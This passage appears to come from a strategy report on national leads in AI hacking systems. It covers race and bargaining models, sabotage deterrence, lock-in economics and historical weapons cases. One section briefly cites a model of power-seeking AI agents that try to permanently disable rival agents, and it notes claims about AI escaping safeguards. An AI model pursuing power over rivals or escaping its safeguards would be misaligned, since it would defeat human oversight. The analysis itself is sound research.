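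The laggard in the example is willing to gamble because its loss would be permanent. A state that is behind in hacking may catch up in six months, so losing the race does it much less harm, and e is smaller even between enemies. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. A lead in one field is less likely to bring such an increase than a lead in every field, although it might if it let a state shut down an opponent's forces during a war.

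Their model also implies that public information about capabilities makes the race safer on balance, except when small leads are very decisive. A state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. When states learn each other's true capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and drop their precautions. Publishing a hacking system's test results should therefore do more good than harm, provided that governments don't believe a few months' lead will be decisive.

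*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. It analysed 338 people who played an online game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

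The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took unsafe steps about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their risk attitudes did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

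The finding about opponents is fairly consistent across the analyses. The effect of being ahead, when both players had just played safe, was statistically significant only when the researchers accounted for each player's first-round choice. Setbacks hurt only the player who caused them, so the game did not test whether people hold back to avoid a disaster that would hurt everyone. The players were also online volunteers playing for small sums, and their situation was very different from that of governments. The experiment makes it plausible that one actor's haste encourages another's, but it is weak evidence that falling behind makes governments reckless.

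### When waiting loses its value

In finance, real options theory holds that a firm that can't undo an investment often gains by delaying it, because it may learn something in the meantime that saves it from a mistake. The value of waiting comes from uncertainty and irreversibility together. A developer that sells online access to a hacking system can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Under the same uncertainty, a developer that is about to publish the weights has more to gain from waiting and should wait longer.

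In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are not delaying AGI, even though it is about as uncertain as an investment can be. In ordinary races, investment theory allows for firms to hold back even when a rival might get there first. Tan answers that an AGI disaster would ruin the country that waited as well as the one that deployed.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose AGI costs 2 to build and is worth 10 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Whoever deploys it, there is a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 200, so the expected loss is 20. Going first is worth 10 − 2 − 20, or −12, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather be first than second. A worse catastrophe would not change that preference, because the expected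 loss is the same whichever country goes first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries rush into a project that they expect to leave them worse off.

Tan argues that smaller disasters would not stop such a race either, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. He finds that the race could stop if the country that causes a disaster bore more of the loss, or if coming second became more attractive. In the example, the leader would stop if a catastrophe would make it lose more than 80 on top of the shared loss. A country would prefer to let its rival go first if coming second were worth more than 8.

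Neither of Tan's main assumptions fits a narrow capability well. A country that comes second in hacking can repair its software, buy defensive services and soon build a similar system, so coming second is still worth a good deal. An accident would also hurt some countries much more than others. If a hacking system escapes and damages foreign hospitals, the country that deployed it may face sanctions or retaliation that a country that waited would avoid. The harm from an accident then no longer cancels out, and waiting regains some of its value. Tan himself reports that experts consider narrow AI safer and less likely to escape its safeguards.

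Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND. Two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other will receive a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later.

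Take A = 10 and B = 4, and assume that a country which accelerates alone is certain to come first, while two countries at the same pace have equal chances. Acceleration by the winner adds a risk that costs each country 2. These numbers are invented, and they produce four results for each country:

| | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the normal pace | 7 | 2 |
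| Country accelerates | 8 | 5 |

Whatever the rival does, the country gains by accelerating. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

Now suppose the added risk lowers payoffs by 4 instead of 2. A country that accelerates alone gets only 6, so it no longer wants to break an agreement to go slowly. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it still gets 3 by accelerating too and nothing by holding back. The countries can therefore settle into both going slowly or both accelerating, depending on what each expects of the other. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of coming first, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

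A short lag has much the same effect as a higher risk. If the country that comes second gets a similar system within months, B might be 7 instead of 4. With the added risk back at 2, two countries that keep to the normal pace get 8.5 each, and one that accelerates alone gets 8. Neither country then gains by breaking the agreement, though each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. This is a reason to share a capability, or at least to let rivals know that they will have it soon. The spread of the capability makes early deployment hard to reverse, but it also reduces the incentive to race.

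The same result depends on Abraham and colleagues' definition of AGI as a discontinuous change, with payoffs materially different from those of existing AI. But the first version of a hacking system may be only somewhat better than the tools other countries already have, and there may be no single moment when somebody wins.

Companies can face the same trap as governments. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Below that size, they expect to gain from reaching it. The market for security software alone is much smaller than the market for a system that could do most kinds of work. But companies now develop hacking ability as part of general models, so the larger market may determine how fast they develop it.

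### Which attack or defence is ready first?

Whether a lead is worth exploiting depends partly on how long attack and defence take to prepare. Two philosophers have modelled this for rival AI agents that seek power and try to disable each other permanently, to find out whether one such agent or several would survive. Their reasoning about time is simple enough to apply to states with hacking systems, as long as one remembers that it was developed for AI agents.

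Call the time needed to prepare an attack A, the time needed to prepare a defence D and the lag L. The leader gains the capability on day 0 and the laggard on day L. Each can begin preparing only when it has the capability. The leader's attack is ready on day A, and the laggard's defences are ready on day L + D. The leader's attack therefore comes first if

A < L + D.

The leader can start its own defences on day 0 and finish them on day D. The laggard's attack is not ready until day A + L, so it succeeds if

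A + L < D.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare and the laggard gets the capability 120 days after the leader. The laggard can attack on day 130. The attack succeeds if the leader's defences take 200 days to build, but fails if they take 100. The laggard is much worse off, because the leader can attack on day 10 and even the faster defences would not protect the laggard until day 220.

The lag therefore protects the leader and exposes the laggard, but shortening it does not necessarily protect the laggard. If the lag falls to 30 days and defences take 100, the laggard's defences will be ready on day 130, still long after the leader can attack. The leader also loses its protection, because the laggard can now attack on day 40. Each side can then attack before the other's defences are ready, which may deter both or lead each to strike first in a crisis.

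Faster defence helps both sides without threatening either. With the original lag of 120 days, the laggard is exposed for 210 days, from day 10 to day 220. If the leader gives the laggard the means to start repairing its software on day 0, the laggard is safe after day 100, and the period of exposure falls to 90 days. Repairs to software that both countries use would have this effect even without direct cooperation. The leader would have to give up some of the flaws it could have exploited.

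The conditions show only whether an attack would succeed, not whether anyone would want to make it. The philosophers assume that a sufficiently powerful agent has a reason to disable its rivals as soon as it can, but a government usually has to consider trade, allies and the risk of retaliation. A cyberattack also doesn't usually cause permanent defeat. Defenders can restore systems from backups, and both sides keep finding and repairing flaws, so there is no single day on which defenders go from exposed to safe.

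The figure for defence also hides large differences between industries. A cloud company might install a repair across its whole network within hours, while a water utility waits months for a safe moment to shut down its equipment. The leader could be ready in one part of its economy and defenceless in another, which makes it hard for any government to be sure that it has passed the dangerous period.

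### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

A rival that fears another's lead could hack or bomb data centres, or recruit somebody inside the leading company, without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence based on this possibility, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If every great power expects others to sabotage a project that approaches dominance, none can safely attempt one.

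*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also finds strong incentives for sabotage. In its simplest model, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead. Root then adds powerful new AGI-derived weapons, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the competition less stable. Repetition has this effect even though it often helps cooperation by letting players punish a betrayal. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as accidents, misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

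The threat behind such deterrence may not be believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

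*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, is less doubtful about intelligence gathering. The institute expects China to follow American work closely and thinks that American projects probably can't prevent this. But it adds that more of the influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore know what an American company had built and still not think it worth attacking. Better spying does not solve the threshold problem, because a government can have accurate test results without knowing which score should alarm it.

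The bargaining case can include the probability s that a sabotage attack prevents the rival's lead. If the rival offers everything it can today, attacking is worthwhile when sN(p1 − p2) > 1 − p1 + c. With a four-period lead and the original numbers, this requires s to be above one half. If the rival offers nothing extra, the condition is sN(p1 − p2) > c, and s only has to be above about one in twelve.

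So a government that receives nothing from the leader might try a low-risk but unreliable form of sabotage, even though it would never start a war. The objection about hundreds of targets is convincing against a campaign to end a country's AI programme, but less so against an attempt to delay one company by a few months. The risk to the saboteur depends on whether the victim can identify it and how the victim responds.

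Lasting sabotage is harder when the capability is software. A company that keeps copies of a model's weights in several places can resume work after losing a data centre, and an attack that interrupts its next training run doesn't affect the model it already has. Lasting sabotage is even less likely to succeed once other people hold copies. If the developer has published the weights, a rival can't eliminate the capability by attacking the developer's data centres.

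In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of the factors that would make preventive attack more or less tempting. They are among the researchers who consider a preventive war over AI least likely. Delaney, who is more worried, thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that its rivals might rationally fight to prevent this. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because reliably disarming a nuclear power would be so difficult. This disagreement about what superintelligence could do matters much less for a lead in hacking, which nobody in this exchange claims would be decisive by itself.

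A bargain might serve both sides better than sabotage or war. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it. A similar pact might work for hacking if the leader shared patches and defensive tools and the laggard stopped developing systems for attack. But the same model often serves for both attack and defense, so the leader would find it hard to tell whether the laggard was complying.

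### Gradual, abrupt and spiky progress

These models differ mainly in how large a shift in power they assume and how suddenly it comes. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario with two nations. The leader in AI can either race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The other nation, which is permanently behind, can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, the weaker nation has no strong reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and can tolerate what happens if it doesn't. If AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker nation may expect to suffer more by waiting than by starting a war. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, since AI is useful to it even without a military threat.

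Pruet and colleagues place "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily able in a few areas, between these two cases. They give security as an example but do not work out what the weaker nation should do. Their example of military planning suggests how a spike might matter. Plans can contain traps, in which a move looks attractive until the opponent's reply several steps later. A side that can plan six moves ahead may set traps that a side that can plan only five will never see. A small improvement in planning then produces a sudden increase in what the leader can do, even though its other abilities have hardly changed.

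A spike can be abrupt in its own field but have little effect on the balance between two countries. In the bargaining case, a hacking lead that reduced the weaker side's share from 0.5 to 0.45 for one period would not cause an attack, because peace would be worth 0.95 to that side and war only 0.9. A lead that briefly paralysed the weaker side's armed forces would be much more serious. If it reduced that side's share to nothing for one period, the leader would have to concede at least 0.9 today to prevent an attack, which is possible but more than most governments would offer.

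The assumption that the weaker nation is permanently behind also fits general AI better than a narrow capability. It might hold for a system that speeds up all further research, because the leader could use that system to extend its lead. A hacking system can help its owner steal research or write better code, but it does not obviously prevent others from building their own. If the weaker side is only months behind, it has a reason to wait, because it may catch up.

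The rival's government may not see the lead as narrow, though. If it takes a lead in hacking as a sign of a broader lead, it will decide whether to attack based on a larger loss of power that lasts many more periods. It might then attack over a system that gave its owner only a few months' advantage.

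## The theory of lock-in, applied to software that can be copied and updated

Choices people make during a lead of a few months can outlast the lead. By the time a rival has an equal hacking system, the first users may have built their routines around the leader's system. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how an early lead can determine later choices, mostly using examples such as keyboards and railways. AI software meets only some of the conditions in their theory.

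### How an early lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models a market in which two technologies compete and each improves as more people adopt it. In the model, chance events can commit the market to the worse technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies might not be enough to change the result.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, explains the model. One type of user naturally prefers technology A, and the other prefers B. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses the technology worth more to them at that moment. A technology's worth depends on the user's own preference and on how many people have already chosen it, because experience with a technology leads to better versions.

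Suppose that a user prefers B by 8 units and that each earlier adoption adds 2 units to a technology's value. If A has nA users and B has nB, this user chooses A when

2(nA − nB) > 8,

which means when A leads by more than 4 users. If each adoption adds only 0.5, A has to lead by more than 16.

At first the lead goes up and down at random, since either type of user may arrive next. But once A is 5 users ahead in the first example, both types choose it, and B never gets another user. To bring B back, a government would have to pay each new user more than A's advantage, which increases with every adoption.

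If the two types are equally common and equally attached to their favourites, a random-walk calculation gives an average of 25 adoptions before one technology wins. When each adoption adds 0.5 instead of 2, the average rises to 289. In this model, weaker benefits from adoption delay lock-in but don't prevent it. The delay gives people more time to find out which technology is better.

Arthur's model assumes that users choose once, keep the version they first received, and choose between technologies that nobody owns. AI software usually violates all three assumptions. A customer of an online model receives later improvements, can choose again next year, and buys from a company that sets the price. Arthur also noted that two competing technologies may both survive if further adoption stops adding benefits. This could happen with hacking systems if a developer learns little from its thousandth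 customer that it didn't learn from the first hundred.

### When lock-in is an avoidable error

Arthur gave another example to show how a market might settle on the worse technology. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, reproduces the value of each technology to the next user, part of which is as follows:

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
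| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, so chooses A. This makes A more attractive, and everyone who follows chooses it too. Yet if 90 people had chosen B, the next would get 31 from it, compared with 19 from A after 90 people had chosen A.

Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that anyone who knew these numbers could profit by preventing the mistake. Suppose a company owns B, nobody owns A, and the values change only after every ten adoptions. To make B as attractive as A, the company would have to pay the first ten users 6 each and the next ten 3 each, or 90 in total. From the thirty-first user onwards, B is worth more than starting again with A, and the company could charge each user up to the difference. By the hundredth user, those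 charges could total 840.

An AI developer could do the same by offering early customers low prices. This might lead the market to the better system and avoid lock-in to a worse one, but it can also leave later customers dependent on the developer, which would recover its money from them once they no longer had a good alternative.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when an army picks one of two equally good hacking systems and keeps it. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. The army might pick the better system, and then the other supplier releases an even better one a year later. In the third, the error is avoidable. Every branch of the army might know that it would gain if they all switched to the other system, even after paying for the switch, but each waits for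 the others.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that avoidable errors are rare, because they happen only when somebody knows of a better option and yet fails to profit from it. Their example is the contest between two videocassette formats, VHS and Betamax. They found that the two were technically very similar, although many people believed that Betamax was better and lost anyway. The main difference was that the larger VHS cassette could record for longer, which mattered to buyers.

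Paul David, the economist who made the typewriter keyboard a famous case of lock-in, disagreed with their classification. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), he argues that rational people would not stay long in a situation if everyone would gain by leaving it, after all the costs of leaving. He uses "lock-in" for a stable situation, good or bad, that people leave only after an outside shock. He adds that the earlier choice may have created the cost of leaving. Leaving may now cost more than it is worth, even though people could have avoided that cost at the start.

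David's last point is important for early deployment because officials who field a system in its first months know very little about how it will turn out. But they can expect to learn more, and can try to make the system easy to abandon. Puffert describes a case in which haste seems to have had lasting effects. According to the economist Robin Cowan, promoters of civilian nuclear power rushed a submarine reactor design into use during the Cold War because showing that nuclear technology had peaceful uses was politically valuable. Engineers then gained so much experience with this design that it remained the rational choice for new reactors. Cowan thinks other designs might have been better if they had received as much work.

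### Which parts of an AI system are hard to replace?

David identified three conditions that together can produce lock-in: parts that have to fit each other, benefits from using what others use, and investments that are hard to reverse. Railways have all three. None of the early nineteenth-century equipment is still in use, but Puffert reports that over half the world's railways have the same distance between the rails as the coal tramways where the engineer George Stephenson gained his experience. As equipment wore out, each new wheel or section of track had to fit the equipment still in use.

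An AI system can last in a similar way. Its weights are easy to copy and replace, and a customer of an online service can often move to a newer model by changing a name in the code. But the new model has to work with the data, tools and people already in place, so an organisation may replace its model every year without changing the rest of the system.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied open-source programs that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the changes that programmers made when a supplier retired a model. The amount of work depended heavily on what the program had used the model for:

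| Type of program | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends written instructions to a model | 2 | 6 |
| Lets a model operate other software | 5 | 63 |
| Gives a model material from a searchable store | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training for its task | 14 | 693 |

Only 62 programs used extra training, so the last figure is uncertain. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, programs that only sent instructions still needed far less work than the others. The other three types were closer together, with medians between 224 and 411 lines. Extra training takes a lot of work to replace because its results don't carry over to the new model, so somebody has to repeat it.

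Training can also make a model depend on the software around it. *DCAS* (2026) tested coding models in several agent frameworks, which are programs that give a model tools and return the results to it. One model scored 49.7 per cent on a set of programming tasks in one framework, but 20.4 per cent in another that its extra training had not covered. Some developers may be able to avoid this problem. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its model performs well in different frameworks, partly because its training data is varied. That is the company's own finding, and *DCAS* found that mixing frameworks in training was not enough by itself.

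Stored data may also need work. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises organisations to test a new model on the old model's notes, rebuild the search indexes completely and keep the original records where policy allows. A security team that had kept only its old model's summaries of a network would have no original records to use in correcting them.

Money and effort can usually solve problems with code and data, but people's habits are slower to change. Sydow et al. (2009) describe how self-reinforcing mechanisms can lead an organisation into lock-in by stages. In a hacking team, operators might learn which of a system's warnings they can ignore, and the team might train its recruits to do the same. If commanders write the system into their doctrine, other units will plan and buy equipment on the assumption that it will be available. Switching to a new model could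 disrupt these habits and plans, even if the new model were better at every task.

Approvals and contracts also cause delays. A new model may need fresh security checks before anyone can use it on secret networks, and a contract may oblige the buyer to keep paying for the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes comparable problems at Verint, which had to replace the model in a customer-service system handling 5.3 million chats a month. The instructions written for the old model worked surprisingly well with other models. But Verint considered only models that had passed checks such as privacy, bias, licensing and cost, and that were available in regions where its customers needed them. Only one of the five finalists was available in all the regions listed. That model could not process files, so Verint chose a second one for that. An army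 would probably have stricter checks, and would also have to revise its doctrine.

### When switching pays

Whether a replacement is worth installing depends on how long the organisation will use it. Suppose a new system saves 10 units a month and costs 30 to install, including retraining and security checks. The organisation breaks even after three months, so it gains 10 if it uses the system for four months and loses 10 if it uses it for only two.

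Frequent updates can therefore discourage an organisation from moving. Suppose that new versions appear now, in two months and in four months. Compared with the system already in use, they save 10, 20 and 30 units a month. Over the next six months, the organisation's net gain depends on which versions it installs and what each installation costs:

| Versions installed | Net gain if each installation costs 30 | Net gain if each installation costs 5 |
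|---|---|---|
| First only | 30 | 55 |
| Second only | 50 | 75 |
| Third only | 30 | 55 |
| All three | 30 | 105 |

If installing a version costs 30, the organisation does best to skip the first version, install the second and ignore the third. If it costs 5, the organisation does best to install all three. Frequent updates therefore help an organisation that can install them cheaply to correct a poor early choice, but give one with expensive procedures a reason to keep what it has, at least for a while.

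Slow approvals make this worse. If security checks take two months and the organisation expects to replace the system four months from now, it will get only two months of use, and an installation that costs 30 will lose money.

An organisation that skips one version is not locked in, because it still expects to move. But the cost of moving may rise as staff forget how they worked before and more data accumulates in the old system's format. If each installation costs more than 80, none of the choices in the table is worthwhile. The organisation then keeps its old system, even though better ones are available and keep improving.

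### Dependence on a model and on its supplier

An organisation can depend on a model because it needs that model's particular behaviour, or on a supplier because it needs the supplier to keep providing a service. An organisation that holds a copy of a model's weights may depend heavily on the model, but the developer can't change or withdraw that copy. A customer of an online service may not care which model it uses, but still depends on the supplier, which can alter the model, raise the price or shut the service down.

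Customers may get little warning before a provider retires a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but can give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for its publicly released models. Kim estimates that programmers made 82 per cent of the changes away from retired models after the shutdown date. Many of the programs changed late may not have been in active use, since reviewers classed only 40 per cent of a sample of the late changes as repairs to a live service.

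Longer notice seems to help. For Anthropic's models, with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 per cent of the changes were late, compared with 13 per cent for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. The comparison is imperfect, because customers of the OpenAI service had to rewrite their code, which gave them more reason to plan ahead. Programs that already had software for switching between suppliers were about as late as the rest.

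Some programs failed without an obvious error. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a security scanner failed in a similar way, it might report that a hospital's software had no flaws when it had not examined the software.

Few programmers left their supplier when it retired a model. Among the changes that named a new model, only 8 per cent moved to another company, while 16 per cent added a second supplier. This doesn't prove that the others were unable to leave. If the retired model's successor costs 10 to install and a competitor's model costs 30, a competitor's model that saves an extra 5 a month takes four months to make up the difference. Verint did change suppliers, replacing an Anthropic model with one from Amazon and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Casey and colleagues had developed their own method for comparing models, which used human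 judgments to correct errors in automatic scoring.

Dependence on a supplier can matter more to a state than dependence on a model, because another government may have power over the supplier. Suppose a country's water companies use a foreign company's hacking system to find flaws in their software. In a crisis, the foreign company's government could order it to cut them off. Fear of this might make the dependent country more cautious, or lead it to build its own system in a hurry. Holding a copy of the model's weights would remove the threat, but the copy would not receive the supplier's improvements, and attackers might soon have something better.

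The developer's freedom to reverse a restricted release therefore leaves its users exposed, whereas people who hold published weights no longer need its permission.

### Why a policy can outlast the software

Replacing a system does not change the rules people made for it. Suppose a government in a crisis lets a hacking system break into foreign networks without an officer approving each attack. Six months later it installs a safer system. If the permission covers "automated systems" in general, it also covers the new one. Officials who want to bring back human approval must then explain why a safer system needs more supervision than the old one did.

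Such a precedent can strengthen itself much as a technology does in Arthur's model. Each attack that causes no disaster makes the next one easier to justify, even if the good result was luck. Lawyers cite the earlier permission, and the officers who used to review attacks move to other jobs.

British coal wagons are a commercial example of rules outlasting the conditions that produced them. In the nineteenth century, collieries owned many of the wagons, and government regulation protected them from unfair treatment by the railways. By the early twentieth century the wagons were small and antiquated, but the railways still had to carry them at set rates or pay high compensation. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott, who found that a modern system would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. The engineering problem could have been solved much earlier, but the owners'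 rights made any solution too expensive for the railways, so the small wagons survived until Britain nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War.

A precedent can also spread between rivals. If a second state drops human approval to keep up with the first, neither may want to restore it alone, even if both would prefer that officers on each side approve every attack. This is lock-in as David defines it. It also raises the risk of escalation, because both states now have systems that can attack before anyone has considered how the other will respond.

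Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about profit applies only weakly here, because a company can pay customers to try a better technology but can't make two governments trust each other. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that economists know less about path dependence outside markets. Governments can still use laws and treaties, and a cautious precedent may last as long as a reckless one. A rule requiring an officer's approval would probably be easiest to establish before the first deployment, when no unit has yet planned its operations without that approval.

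## What earlier weapons and software suggest

Governments have often fielded a weapon before any rival could match it, and historians can now read many of the officials' documents from the time. Five such cases range from a battleship to a stolen computer program. One concerns MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), warheads that share one missile but fly to separate targets.

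| What the leader fielded | Length of the lead | How rivals reacted | What the leader could no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought* (Britain, 1906) | About three years | Germany built the same type of ship | Rely on its large fleet of older battleships |
| Atomic bomb (United States, 1945) | Four years | The Soviet Union began a crash programme | Negotiate controls while no other country had the bomb |
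| MIRVs (United States, 1970) | Four to five years | The Soviet Union put more warheads on larger missiles | Get a ban before both sides had tested them |
| Stealth aircraft (United States, 1983) | Over thirty years before China fielded a stealth fighter | Spying, copying and better air defences | Restart F-22 production cheaply after ending it |
| Stuxnet and EternalBlue (United States, before 2010 and 2017) | Over five years of secret use for EternalBlue | Other states and criminals reused the code | Recall the code |

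### Dreadnought and the ships it replaced

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) says HMS *Dreadnought* had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, as well as higher speed and better armour. It made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* (Sandhaus) points out that the new ship wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opportunity.

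Germany was badly placed to match *Dreadnought*. Its shipyards had only about a decade of serious experience with warships. Its navy had known of the idea behind the ship since 1903 but ignored it, and had stopped research on turbines and long-range guns. Even so, Gilli and Gilli find that Germany matched the British design within three to five years. By 1911 German firms were making turbines as good as Britain's, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 both fleets hit with between 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of their shots.

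Britain stayed ahead in numbers for longer. When Germany's first dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, Britain already had five dreadnoughts and three battle cruisers, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

*Dreadnought* made the existing naval race between Britain and Germany more expensive but did not start it. Germany added the new types to its building programme in the Navy Bill of 1906, which provided for three large ships a year, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Lambi, a historian of the German navy, shows that Admiral Tirpitz had announced as early as 1901–02 that he intended to bring in a new bill, because the existing law would soon let the building rate fall. The British Cabinet felt the cost too, and the Churchill Archives Centre records that the naval estimates of 1908 took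 ministers by surprise.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The Soviet Union had a small atomic project before anyone had used a bomb, and spies kept it informed about the American one. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin's government made the project a national priority. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb, a close copy of an American design, in August 1949. The use of the bomb seems to have sped up the Soviet effort more than the bomb's existence did, though Stalin might have expanded the project anyway once the war was over.

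The atomic monopoly gave the United States a motive for preventive war, since its lead was bound to end. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners after 1945 and influenced their work. They had in mind striking an enemy that appeared to threaten the country with air attack, which lies somewhere between preventive and pre-emptive attack. Americans prided themselves on never striking first, so leaders often recommended the idea in cryptic language. One exception was Navy Secretary Francis Matthews, who spoke publicly in August 1950 of going to war to compel peace. The government disowned the speech.

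No attack followed, plausibly for several reasons. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence also thought in the summer of 1949 that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, so officials saw no deadline that year. The ideal that Gentile describes may also have mattered, but nobody can tell how strongly it would have held if officials had expected a quick and certain victory. By the time the American arsenal was large enough to make victory more plausible, the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

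This fits the earlier conclusion that a leader's temptation depends on how long its gains would last. The United States would have had to occupy or repeatedly bomb a huge country to make its monopoly permanent.

The monopoly still had lasting effects. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, any such plan required two states to disarm. About five months later, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

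American secrecy also led an ally to build its own bomb. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, a partner in the wartime project. Britain then developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A restricted release of an AI capability could likewise lead a capable ally that is left out to build its own.

### How MIRVs became a shared problem

MIRVs, which let one missile carry several independently targeted warheads, worried people because both sides knew that whoever fired first would do much better. Suppose two states each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker can destroy only 500 silos and uses all its missiles to do it. If each missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

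The real balance was less fragile, because missiles on submarines would have survived such an attack. But the example shows how a weapon that helps its first owner can leave both sides less secure once each has it.

The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in 1968 and first deployed them in 1970, on the Minuteman III missile. The main official reason was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union began its own flight tests in 1973 and had deployed MIRVs by the middle of the decade. Its missiles were larger, and the SS-18 could carry ten warheads, compared with three on the Minuteman III. By the late 1970s, American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the first MIRVs were deployed, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

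The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, but each rejected the other's terms. The American proposal would have banned both testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory, and it had not yet tested a MIRV, so the proposal would have kept it behind. It proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing, which would have let it catch up.

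In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. This removed much of the official reason for MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each with its own target), but neither side gave them up. By then the American armed forces had bought the missiles and planned their targets around them, and the Soviet Union was not going to stop before testing its own.

A ban on MIRVs became harder to verify once both sides had finished testing them. Radar can track a flight test and satellites can count silos, but neither can show how many warheads a missile in its silo carries. The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with this by counting every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as if it carried them, and it limited the number of such missiles rather than banning them. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.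 Russia abandoned it in 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences.

By 2014, the United States had cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each. It could therefore reverse, with difficulty, its own decision to deploy multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), but not the Soviet Union's. MIRVs raised the danger of escalation in a crisis and locked both sides in, although the original US lead lasted no more than five years.

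### Why stealth was slow to spread

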